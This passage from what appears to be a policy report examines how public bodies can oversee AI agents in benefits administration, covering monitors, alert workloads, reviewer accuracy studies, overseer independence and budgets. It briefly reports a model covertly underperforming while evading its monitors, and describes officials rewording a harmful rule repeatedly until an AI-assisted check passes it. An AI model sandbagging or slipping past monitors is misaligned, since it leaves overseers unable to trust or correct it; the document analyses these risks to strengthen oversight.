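This problem is worse if Ilves is right about where agents are useful. He told РБК-Україна that earlier government technology was good at automating processes with a clear right answer, such as entitlement to a payment, whereas agents are useful where a case needs judgement, such as a building permit. Governments would then use agents mostly where rules are hardest to write.

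Supporters reasonably reply that the check only has to pick out the cases in which a person should settle the legal question. A program can easily test whether a change lowers a payment, even if it can't easily test whether someone has moved out. The drawback is that officials have to look at many correct changes. A check on proposed actions also cannot catch something the agent fails to do. If a claimant writes that she has had a baby and the agent does not update her household, the program has no proposed change to hold, and she misses out on extra support.

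### A monitor can make the agent's mistakes

Where fixed rules are too crude, an office could use a second language model to check whether the proposed change follows from the claimant's message. But if both models come from the same family, or have the same vague instructions, the second may repeat the first's mistake of taking "away on a course" to mean "moved out", so their agreement adds little assurance that the change is correct.

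Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last, so an office would have to retest the monitor as well as the agent. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

A check is more useful if it draws on information the agent did not have. The office could message the claimant that it is about to record that her son has moved out, then wait a few days for a correction before saving the change. She knows whether he has left, while a second model would have only the same text the agent used. The office could also give the monitor a monthly test with planted errors, like the one Green would give caseworkers.

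### Alerts are useless without staff

Even a good monitor makes work for people. Suppose the benefits agent takes two faulty steps a day and the monitor catches both, but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound steps. The monitor sends 32 alerts a day, 30 of them false. Checking them at ten minutes each takes more than five hours. Fifty agents would produce 1,600 alerts a day, enough work for 38 people.

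That is about a tenth of the staff needed to read every step. But Rojas wants software to do this work because his department is short of people, and someone still has to read its reports. The Inter-American Development Bank judges that most governments still lack the institutional, legal and technical capacity to manage the risks of agents at scale.

An office could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would probably miss more faults. The office could also set the agent to lose its powers whenever an alert goes unanswered, which protects claimants from further errors. But if the office has too few people to answer alerts, the agent will often lose its powers, and caseworkers will have to update the household records by hand.

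## Whether operating staff can supervise agents well

The four proposals differ first on whether caseworkers reliably notice an agent's mistakes. If they do, a public body has good reason to move oversight into the department that uses the agent. Otherwise, a daily queue of held changes mostly gives the office a false sense of security, and specialists, outside reviewers or software have to do more of the oversight.

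### The older evidence against human checking

Green sorted his 41 policy documents by their approach to human oversight. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as the EU's data protection regulation does. An agency can get round such a rule by having a clerk routinely approve the machine's decisions. Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal system could have a large effect on people's lives. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word.

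Those seven suggest that a meaningful check needs a reviewer who can overrule the system, understands how it works, and weighs other information instead of relying on it. Green found little evidence that any of this helps. American judges often overruled risk scores, typically to detain people whom the score would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more.

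Much of this is due to automation bias, which takes two forms. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when a caseworker at the benefits office never opens the closed enquiry. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, as when a deputy approves the wrong household size with the claimant's message in front of her.

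*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves. The EU's AI Act responds to such findings by requiring overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Awareness is probably not enough, because the studies Green cites found that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

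Most of these experiments date from the 1990s to 2021, and they concern cockpit aids, risk scores and face matching, which give a person one recommendation to accept or reject. Green also reports an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their risk model's errors.

Green argues that an agency usually adopts software because it does a task better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than the original work. This argument doesn't depend on the age of the experiments. The problem is serious with a risk score, which predicts something no official can know. It matters less for the household update, because an experienced caseworker knows the rule on temporary absence and can read what the claimant wrote.

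### What newer studies found

There is little good evidence on how well people supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on human oversight as either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The studies below share this weakness, but some involve work fairly close to the benefits office's.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food benefits programme. Thirty-one, chosen at random, worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% by choosing in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

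Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the answers right. With a chatbot that was almost always right, the figure rose by 27 percentage points. But on easy questions, which 75% of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy to about 30%, although that comparison included only four questions. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even with a perfect chatbot, so trusting the machine too much doesn't fully explain their mistakes. They couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, and their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy.

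The task differs from supervising an agent, so the results could understate how well staff would do that job. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and a typical answer took under 40 seconds. These caseworkers also help with many programmes, whereas a benefits official usually knows a few well. However, years of experience made little difference to the scores.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the work of supervising an agent, though it studied programmers instead of officials. Its 36 participants used an agent that wrote code straight into a file. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that, like the faulty household update, passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect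 in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

A better activity log may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used an agent that worked in a web browser and recorded its steps to compare the price of an aquarium's annual passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

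The researchers then tried different ways of summarising the log. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, although the two designs were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked "reasonable". The benefits agent's steps in the housing case would also look reasonable.

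The last study built the checklist into the log. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77% compared with 73% with the old display (a standardised effect of 0.18, below the 0.2 usually called small). Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, a large effect of 0.85. The study had only twelve participants, so the size of both effects is uncertain, but an office should not assume that a clearer screen makes its reviewers more accurate.

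Public bodies should not rely on whether staff like a tool to judge how well they work with it. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. A language model drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers, and the officials edited them. They worked with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 drafts from past claims. All eight called the tool useful. But when the state's quality reviewers compared the drafts without knowing which had been produced with the tool, they found no clear difference in quality. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which could easily be due to chance. The trial cannot show how well the officials would supervise an agent, because they were improving drafts rather than looking for an agent's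 errors.

### When people do oversee well

The more advanced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports Schmitz and colleagues' view that an overseer has to know the subject.

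Feedback may help too. Between the two rounds of the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the rise, because no participants did both rounds without feedback. Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 when they didn't), though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

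A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The exact rates mean little with so few tasks, but a reviewer in the benefits office would see long runs of correct changes between faulty ones, and attention seems to fade during such runs.

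Experts working with agents on real problems also catch things that the agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person noticed only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the team's specialised agents made. These low shares matter less because agents corrected many errors themselves. In one case, the person saw that the measurements were stuck on a grid of 0.05 millimetres although the settings allowed steps of 0.01, which takes knowledge of what the measurements should look like. An agent then corrected the underlying code.

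Judges are another partial exception to Green's pessimism. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a 2025 study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm advising them. The better judges seem to have used relevant information beyond the algorithm's recommendation, such as violent charges. The weaker ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. All the judges were experienced and could overrule the algorithm. A benefits office therefore can't assume that a good caseworker will be a good overseer, and should test each person on cases with known answers.

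### A day with 30,000 actions

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that human oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, since even good reviewers can judge only what they see.

Suppose the benefits office has expanded its agent's use, and the agent now handles 3,000 enquiries a day and takes ten actions on each. Checking all 30,000 actions at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days. The office instead checks a random 2%, which is 600 actions and takes 20 hours.

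Suppose 30 of the day's actions are faulty. Each has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 30 is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. However careful they are, the reviewers would see no faulty actions on more than half of such days.

Random samples are better at finding a recurring fault. If the agent makes 30 mistakes of the same type every day, the chance that five days of samples contain none of them is about 5%, but by then the agent has made 150 faulty changes. Reviewers may also miss a mistake that is in the sample. If they recognise 39% of faults, as the programmers did, the chance that they find none in five days rises to 31%.

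Staff can use the same 20 hours much better if alerts show them which actions to check. Suppose software picks the 600 most suspicious-looking actions, and these include 24 of the 30 faulty ones. The table shows the results for an average day.

| Share of faults that reviewers recognise | Caught with a random sample | Caught with alerts | Missed despite alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 24 | 6 |
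| 80% | 0.5 | 19 | 11 |
| 39% | 0.2 | 9 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |

Alerts catch 40 times as many faults as the random sample, whatever the reviewers' skill. But if reviewers recognise only 39% of the faults they see, they catch about 9 of the 30 faulty actions, and the other 21 get through. Software that flagged all 30 would raise the number caught only to about 12, whereas a detection rate of 80% with the existing alerts would raise it to 19.

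Reviewers can also block correct changes. If they block 5% of the 576 correct changes among the 600 alerts, they hold up about 29 a day, which is more than the 24 faulty changes they could catch.

Two minutes may also be too little time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check only the income in a food benefits case, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. A single action is smaller than a case, but 600 reviews at five minutes each would take 50 hours.

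Chohlas-Wood used federal records of real payment errors to simulate ways of choosing cases for a second check before the state pays. One ranks cases by a statistical risk score. Another adds AI flags for specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. Using risk scores alone to get a state's error rate below 6%, the threshold for federal penalties, typically cost about seven times as much as using scores and flags together.

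Part of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged, but takes ten minutes to search an unflagged part of the case and succeeds only half the time. The combination remained cheaper in most states when these numbers changed, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag such errors reliably. The simulation also covers mistakes in ordinary casework, not mistakes made by an agent.

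Its other result is a good reason to keep some checks that do not depend on alerts. Flags alone brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. Adding risk scores raised that to 26, because the flags could not reveal income that an applicant never reported. In the benefits office, six faulty actions a day set off no alert, and reviewers would never see that kind of mistake if they spent all their review time on alerts.

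### Why tests before launch don't fill the gap

Reviewers would have less to catch if the office found more of the agent's faults before launch. Developers usually test AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on research about public administration to decide what a useful benchmark for government would have to do:

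- It is process-based, which means that it tests meaningful tasks and links them, so that later steps depend on earlier ones.
- It is realistic. The tasks, data and tools resemble those of the actual job, in roughly the same mix.
- It is specific to the public sector, or at least covers work with the same legal demands.
- It reports the cost of running the agent and whether the agent treats different groups fairly, as well as how often it succeeds.

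The household case shows why the links between tasks matter, because a benchmark that scored only the letter to the claimant would give the agent full marks.

In January 2026, the researchers reported that none of more than 1,300 benchmark papers met all the criteria. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, in fields such as courts, climate finance and logistics. Fairness was reported least often, in 1.9% of the papers, and only one paper reported both cost and fairness.

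The researchers labelled 54 papers by hand to check a language model, which did most of the sorting. Its labels agreed poorly with theirs on whether a benchmark was process-based, and it used a stricter definition of public-sector work, so there may be more than eight suitable benchmarks. The main finding is more reliable, because a complete benchmark has to report both cost and fairness, and the model's labels agreed well with the researchers' on both.

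Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether models can help people navigate SNAP, and it reports what each test costs. In October 2026, the best model scored 76.93%. The benchmark is useful to an office choosing a model for a benefits chatbot, but it doesn't show how often an agent would misread a temporary absence and change the household record.

No benchmark could cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, either, because developers build agents to be flexible, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. Thorough tests of many-step work also cost more than most organisations can afford. The paper concludes that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs, which means supervision still depends on how well they do it.

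A public body can still write its own narrow test. Gosciak and colleagues wrote 770 questions based on the kinds of error that auditors find in real food benefits cases, and two quality-control experts confirmed each answer. The benefits office could build a similar test from 200 old messages about courses, hospital stays and work away from home. Caseworkers would supply the correct household size for each message, and a specialist would run the agent on copies of the files and compare the records it changed with the caseworkers' answers.

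### Dividing the work between caseworkers and specialists

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an AI's output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The studies suggest that an office needs both kinds of expert and should not expect one person to fill both roles.

Operating staff can plausibly decide individual cases in their own field if someone brings them the right ones. The reviewer needs to see the claimant's message, the proposed change and its effect on the payment side by side, and she needs enough time to look up the rule. She would probably do better if she wrote down the household size before seeing the agent's answer. Green mentions experiments in which people used an algorithm better after making a preliminary decision. Staff can also supply the correct answers for tests,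 and they should be able to pause the agent, as the invented agent supervisor could.

Specialists should draw the random samples, set the alerts, compare error rates between groups of claimants and run the tests before launch. Operating staff should not have to search long logs for unknown faults or estimate the agent's overall reliability. The caseworkers in Los Angeles could not judge a chatbot's accuracy after 45 questions, and a reviewer who sees only suspicious cases has an even less representative sample. Schmitz and colleagues would give operating staff a larger part in monitoring and evaluation, which can work if specialists handle the statistics and choose what the staff review.

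Specialists also have to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, because reviewers who miss a fault usually feel confident that they haven't. The specialists could repeat Green's test every month by planting errors in the live queue, provided they remove them before anyone's payment changes. Finding 16 of 20 would be some evidence that the queue protects claimants, but if reviewers find only eight, the office should give them more time for each case or stop the agent from changing household records until they do better.

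## Whether combined roles weaken independent judgement

A caseworker who can spot an agent's mistakes may still have reasons to keep quiet about them. Suppose the benefits office aims to close 95% of enquiries within two days, and the agent supervisor finds a fault in the last week of the month. If she suspends the agent's work on household changes, her colleagues have to make about 20 a day by hand. At 15 minutes each, that adds five hours of work a day, and the office may miss its target.

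### The argument, premise by premise

The case against combining operational work with oversight rests on four claims:

1. Staff inside a department notice faults that outsiders miss, and can act on them sooner.
2. An overseer who shares the department's targets pays a price for reporting a fault.
3. The price is high enough that she overlooks some faults or reports them late.
4. A separate overseer would miss fewer faults through ignorance than she passes over to protect the department.

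Both sides can accept that overseers who are close to the work know more and act faster. Reporting a problem also harms overseers when their manager judges them by the department's output. The agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied had heavy workloads, so it is easy to imagine pressure there to keep a useful agent running.

It is less certain that the pressure changes what overseers do. Even an honest overseer can give in to it. If an agent removes a claimant's son from the household after he rents a room near his college, the overseer has to judge whether the agent was wrong, and at the end of the month it is tempting to accept the decision as close enough. But she may also care about the claimants, and her team will have to deal with their complaints. A separate unit has its own bias, because it does not do the work that piles up while it deliberates. That may be one reason the German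 officials found approvals adversarial.

Suppose the agent makes 20 faulty changes. The supervisor recognises 16 of them but keeps quiet about four, so she reports 12. A separate overseer who knows less about benefits recognises eight and reports them all. The separate overseer would report more faults only if the supervisor hid more than half of those she recognised. But the supervisor is most tempted to hide faults that would require a suspension, and these probably affect the most claimants.

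### Independence of reporting line, task and budget

"Independent" can mean several things, and an overseer may be independent in one way but not in another.

A supervisor's independence in her reporting line depends on who can instruct, appraise and dismiss her. If the head of benefits can do all three, she has no such independence. In a matrix structure she has some, because she also answers to a central specialist.

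Independence of task means that a reviewer does not check their own work. The central specialist has a separate reporting line, but lacks independence of task if they write a correction for the agent and then confirm that the fault is gone. The reviewer whom US agencies must use before launch has independence of task, having taken no part in developing the system, but works for the same agency.

A supervisor's budgetary independence depends on who pays for her time and tools. The head of benefits could leave her powers untouched and still weaken her oversight by giving her a full caseload. A department could likewise stop paying for the software that a central unit uses to monitor it.

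### What EU law requires of data protection officers

EU law has already settled much of this question for one kind of overseer, the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on data protection law, monitors its compliance, and deals with the regulator. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), nobody may instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer may be an employee and may have other duties, provided those duties do not create a conflict of interests.

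*X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), addressed the meaning of that last condition. FC, an X-FAB employee since 1993, chaired its works council, which represents the staff. In June 2015 the company, its parent and the parent's other German subsidiaries each made him their data protection officer. They dismissed him from that role in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's state data protection authority. He sued, and X-FAB argued that the two posts were incompatible. Two German courts sided with FC before the Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

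The CJEU held that the GDPR does not make a data protection officer's duties fundamentally incompatible with other work. But a conflict may exist if the other work would have the officer determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the officer has to review those independently. National courts decide this case by case, looking at the organisation's structure and rules, so the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether FC had a conflict.

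They also ruled that a country may give officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does, as Germany does by requiring just cause. But this protection may not force an organisation to keep an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or has a conflict of interests. The law protects officers so that the job gets done properly, which takes priority over keeping a particular officer.

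This is looser than the standalone position that Schmitz and colleagues describe as a legal requirement. An officer can work part-time in another role, even in the benefits department, as long as that role does not involve deciding how the department uses personal data. Here is how the test might apply to the benefits agent:

| Task | Could the data protection officer do it? |
|---|---|
| Decide which records the agent may read, and why | No, because this determines the objectives and methods of processing |
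| Enter settings that the head of benefits has chosen | Doubtful, because instructions usually leave some choices to the person configuring the software |
| Advise the office to block access to bank details | Yes, because the head of benefits still decides |
| Check the activity log for files the agent had no need to open | Yes, because this is monitoring |
| Suspend the agent after a data leak | Unclear, because this changes how the office processes data, if only by stopping it |

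The officer should not configure the agent. *Two hats, many clashes*, by the law firm Matheson, gives a similar example, a data protection officer who is also the chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

The rule does not cover the agent supervisor, so under the GDPR the supervisor may set up the agent and then judge the result. A public body could still sensibly adopt the principle that whoever reviews an agent's objectives and methods should not have chosen them.

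### Operating managers, risk staff and internal audit

Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used the accountants' three lines model, which separates operating managers, specialist risk staff and internal auditors. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. In its position paper, the IIA describes the lines as roles rather than parts of an organisation's structure, so one person can sometimes fill two of them.

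| Combined duties | Example in the benefits office | The IIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Operating work and risk oversight | A caseworker also supervises the agent | Allowed, even in one person |
| Risk oversight and internal audit | Internal auditors run the daily monitoring | Possible, but somebody else must audit the monitoring |
| Operating work and internal audit | An internal auditor approves household changes | Incompatible with independence, because auditors must not make managers' decisions |

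The IIA does not object in principle to an integrated governance role. It also holds that specialist risk staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line, because their advice and challenges are part of how managers reach decisions. If that is right, a standalone compliance unit is less independent than it looks. The IIA does allow the heads of risk and compliance to report directly to the board, and the law requires some regulated financial institutions to arrange this.

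The IIA replaced the paper on 8 July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the new text reaffirms that an organisation needs safeguards when its chief auditor takes on risk oversight. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, adds that specialist staff should keep enough distance from operating managers to identify patterns and emerging risks. This is a reason to separate the roles even if everybody is honest, because a central specialist can notice that agents in four departments misread absences in the same way, while an agent supervisor sees only one department's cases.

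The model fits government imperfectly. The IIA wants auditors to answer to a board that hires and fires the chief auditor, but in a ministry they may answer to the head of the department, who may also have championed the agent. Caputo suggests that agencies use their own audit units, but if such a unit reads the agent's activity log every day and the department comes to rely on this, the unit is running a control and can no longer audit that control independently.

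### Evidence on embedded oversight

There is little direct evidence on whether embedded overseers lose their independent judgement. In a 2026 survey of audit and risk professionals, 80% said that risk oversight and internal audit had no shared duties that threatened the auditors' independence. The IIA's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy Between Internal Audit and Risk Management* concludes that concerns about such threats largely "remain theoretical". This reading is too generous, because the respondents were assessing arrangements in their own profession, and people whose judgement has weakened are badly placed to notice it. The survey also covered auditors who work with risk staff, not caseworkers who oversee a tool their own team depends on.

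In *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), Protecht, which sells risk management software, calls the IIA's safeguards sensible but argues that they do not resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work.

The German steering teams that included compliance specialists are closer to the proposal, and their members reported smoother approvals. But approvals may have gone smoothly either because the specialists raised problems early or because they stopped objecting, and the interviews cannot show which.

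The financial rules that give risk officers a direct line to the board show that lawmakers distrusted the alternative, but we can't tell from them how many faults they have brought to light. The X-FAB case is limited in a similar way. FC held both posts for two and a half years, and the company argued that this risked a conflict, not that he had overlooked a fault.

A public body could test this by planting the same errors in several departments, some with an embedded overseer and some with a separate one, and counting how many each overseer reports. Some of the errors should be serious enough to require suspending the agent in a busy week, to test whether overseers are willing to report errors that disrupt the department's work, as well as whether they notice them.

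### A new government inherits the system

Reporting lines can protect an overseer from her manager, but a new government may change them. In the United States, Caputo writes, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's power to shield expert agencies from presidential removal. The administration has also created a class of career posts from which it can dismiss people without the usual procedures and appeals. An official overseeing AI in such a post would have little protection against a president who wanted a different conclusion.

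Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to examine what a government could do with an oversight system it inherits. In the model, a well-meaning government introduces AI and builds a procedure to check that official actions are lawful. A later government may want to weaken courts, opponents or other limits on its power while appearing to obey the law.

Peterson divides all possible government actions into the clearly permitted, the contested and the clearly forbidden. The checking procedure either passes or flags each action. In the benefits office, asking for a missing payslip is permitted, and refusing support to members of an opposition party is forbidden. Demanding extra proof of address in districts that happen to vote for the opposition might be contested. If the procedure flagged that demand, officials could keep rewording and resubmitting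 it, learning from each result, until a version passed.

Peterson calls the line between actions that pass and actions that are flagged the "alignment surface". A stable line helps honest officials and auditors because they know what to expect, but it helps a dishonest successor for the same reason. In an ordinary bureaucracy, the successor would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and some would refuse or talk to the press.

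### The threshold

A harmful rule is more likely to pass eventually if it can be proposed repeatedly. If each version has a 1% chance of passing and staying in force long enough to matter, five independent attempts have a 5% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts have a 39% chance.

Peterson turns this into a formula. Scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through the AI-assisted procedure. Codification, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardised and repeatable its answers are. The danger that exists even without a standardised procedure is μ₀, and η measures how much the procedure adds to it. Stronger safeguards lower both. The chance that the successor gets at least one harmful action through is

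p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

If society will tolerate a chance of at most p̄, the system has to satisfy

μ₀ + ηxs ≤ −ln(1 − p̄).

Some invented numbers show how this works. For a tolerable chance of 10%, the right-hand side is about 0.105. If μ₀ is 0.02, η is 0.4 and codification is 0.5, the government can put 43% of its decisions through the procedure before it crosses the threshold. If codification rises to 0.8, the limit falls to 27%. Safeguards that halve η would then raise the limit to 53%.

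Governments may find it hard to keep codification low as they expand. As more cases go through the procedure, the available staff can examine fewer of the uncertain ones by hand, so officials have to replace judgement with firm rules.

### The codification dilemma

Standardised rules and records also prevent abuse, because they make openly illegal actions easier to detect. Peterson therefore adds F₀, the chance that open abuse succeeds, and calculates the chance that at least one kind of abuse does:

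F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

In this example every decision goes through the procedure (x = 1), and μ₀ and η are still 0.02 and 0.4. Open abuse succeeds half the time without codification and becomes rarer as codification rises, quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 51% |
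| 0.5 | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| 1 | 2% | 34% | 36% |

The first half of the reform makes the country much safer, and the second half makes it less safe. Further codification increases the total risk when

(1 − F₀)ηx > −∂F₀/∂s.

The left side reflects how much more lawful-looking abuse it makes possible, and the right side reflects how much open abuse it still prevents. In this example, the two sides are equal at a codification of about 0.48.

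The dilemma depends on reforms that both improve a government's records and make the pass-or-flag answers more predictable to insiders. In the model, improving only the records, so that outsiders can see what happened, always lowers the risk, while making only the answers more predictable always raises it. Clearer law could also remove the dilemma. If a statute defined a temporary absence as anything under six months, a successor would have much less to probe. Peterson accepts that the reversal may disappear if codification shrinks the contested area fast enough, but he doubts that codification can settle disputes rooted in conflicting values.

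### Why the system is hard to unwind

Suppose a budget crisis pushes codification from 0.5 to 0.8 in a government that puts 43% of its decisions through the procedure. The chance of successful lawful-looking abuse then rises from 10% to about 15%. After the crisis, a democratic government wants to undo the damage. Peterson assumes that it keeps the scale and the records, because public services now depend on them, and can only make the answers less standardised.

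Increasing codification means rebuilding workflows, and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. Larger systems cost more to change. The government stops when another step would cost more than it is worth, perhaps at a codification of 0.6, which leaves the risk at about 12%.

Peterson writes that the political value of repair falls as the work proceeds. His formula implies the opposite, because each equal step of repair reduces the risk by slightly more than the last. A government would therefore leave the repair incomplete only because of the cost of the work or the administrative benefits it gives up. Peterson assumes that these outweigh the gain before the government gets back below the threshold. His model shows when a government would stop too early, but it doesn't show that real governments do so.

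The same caution applies to the rest of the model. It contains no field data, and nobody has measured η for a benefits office or a ministry. Peterson does offer testable predictions. For example, after a change of government, contested actions should clear official procedures more often where AI-assisted checks are widespread and standardised.

### The safeguards Peterson proposes

Peterson recommends three kinds of safeguard, which a benefits office could adapt as follows:

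- **Limit the attempts.** The office restricts who may submit a new rule for checking and how many versions they may try.
- **Separate evaluation from operation.** A unit that the head of benefits does not control tests each rule, so officials can't easily turn its feedback into a version that passes.
- **Speed up challenges and remedies.** Claimants and courts can get a harmful rule reversed before it has done lasting damage.

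Separating evaluation from operation conflicts with the case for integrated roles. But Peterson's account of ordinary bureaucracy also supports that case, because 30 caseworkers who can each hold a suspicious change are harder to manipulate than one central rule. Restricting feedback also has a drawback, because caseworkers may need it to get better at finding faults, as the programmers seem to have done. The office should therefore limit the feedback given to people who propose new rules, but let those who review individual cases see their results.

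### Dividing the duties

Being close to the daily work helps a supervisor most when judging a single case. Sharing targets with the team that runs the agent does most harm when the supervisor has to report on the agent's overall record or decide whether it may restart after being stopped. A public body can keep much of the benefit of both closeness and independence by letting staff near the work judge single cases and giving the reporting and restart decisions to people who don't share the team's targets.

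The agent supervisor would keep her power to pause the agent, but the office would not appraise her on how many enquiries the department closes, and it would exclude any day on which the agent was paused from the 95% target. These changes would remove much of her reason to overlook a fault, while keeping oversight with the person best able to see one. The head of benefits would need the central specialist's agreement to give her extra cases during the hours set aside for oversight.

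The central specialist would send the agent's error rates to the head of the public body and the head of benefits at the same time, so that nobody could play them down first. If one specialist corrects the agent, another should confirm that the correction works. A small municipality with only one specialist could borrow one from a neighbouring municipality for that check.

The data protection officer would advise on and monitor the agent's access to personal data, but would not choose the settings. Internal auditors would check the specialist's figures from time to time and leave daily monitoring to others. Whoever writes a rule for the agent would not run the final test of that rule. The office would record every version submitted, including those that failed, and give outside auditors access to the record. Auditors would have reason to ask why a rule about proof of address went through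 forty versions, even if the last one passed.

This arrangement slows the agent's restart. If the second specialist takes two days to confirm a correction, caseworkers spend ten more hours changing household records by hand. That delay is reasonable when the agent has been lowering people's payments, but the office could allow a quicker restart for faults that only affect the wording of letters.

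## What budgets, staffing and law allow

To divide the duties this way, a benefits office would need half a caseworker's post for the agent supervisor, a trained deputy, a share of a central specialist's time, and a second specialist who can confirm corrections, all for as long as the agent runs. But governments mostly fund software as projects, and many have lost the specialists they would need. The law supports some of the four proposals more than others.

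### Why approval is easier to pay for

A business case is a request for money to deliver a project. A test before launch or an impact assessment is easy to include because it has a price and an end date. Supervision has no end date, so when the project board disbands, its cost moves to the operating department's running budget, where it competes with caseworkers' pay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the test before launch costs $40,000 and half a supervisor's post costs $45,000 a year. The two costs are about equal in the agent's first year, but over five years supervision costs $225,000, more than five times as much as the test.

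Of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey, 32 fund AI in government, 15 with dedicated money and 17 from their general digital budgets. In the OECD's examples of such funding, the money goes to building or trying out systems. France's incubator spends an average of €100,000 per project on hiring specialists. One Danish fund spent about €26 million on 40 projects, and Türkiye spent about €4 million on 41. A department could set aside part of a grant like these for supervision, but the grant would probably run out while the agent was still in use.

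In 2026, EU legislators required that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, receive "adequate resources" for enforcement. They specified no amount, and the funding is subject to the normal budget procedure (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The money is for enforcing the law, so it would not pay for a benefits office to monitor its own AI agent.

In FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*, two McKinsey partners recommend that agencies give AI its own budget with a named owner and link every request to the programme that made it. This would at least show what a monitor costs. But they also want agencies to judge spending by results such as the cost of processing each benefits claim. By that measure a monitor only adds cost, unless the agency also counts the wrong payments it prevents.

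Agencies have trouble estimating these costs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how US agencies buy AI, and officials named continuous evaluation and overall cost among their difficulties. Staff connected with Project Linchpin, an Army AI programme, said agencies often underestimate what it costs to keep the infrastructure running, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

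### What usage-based prices mean for software monitors

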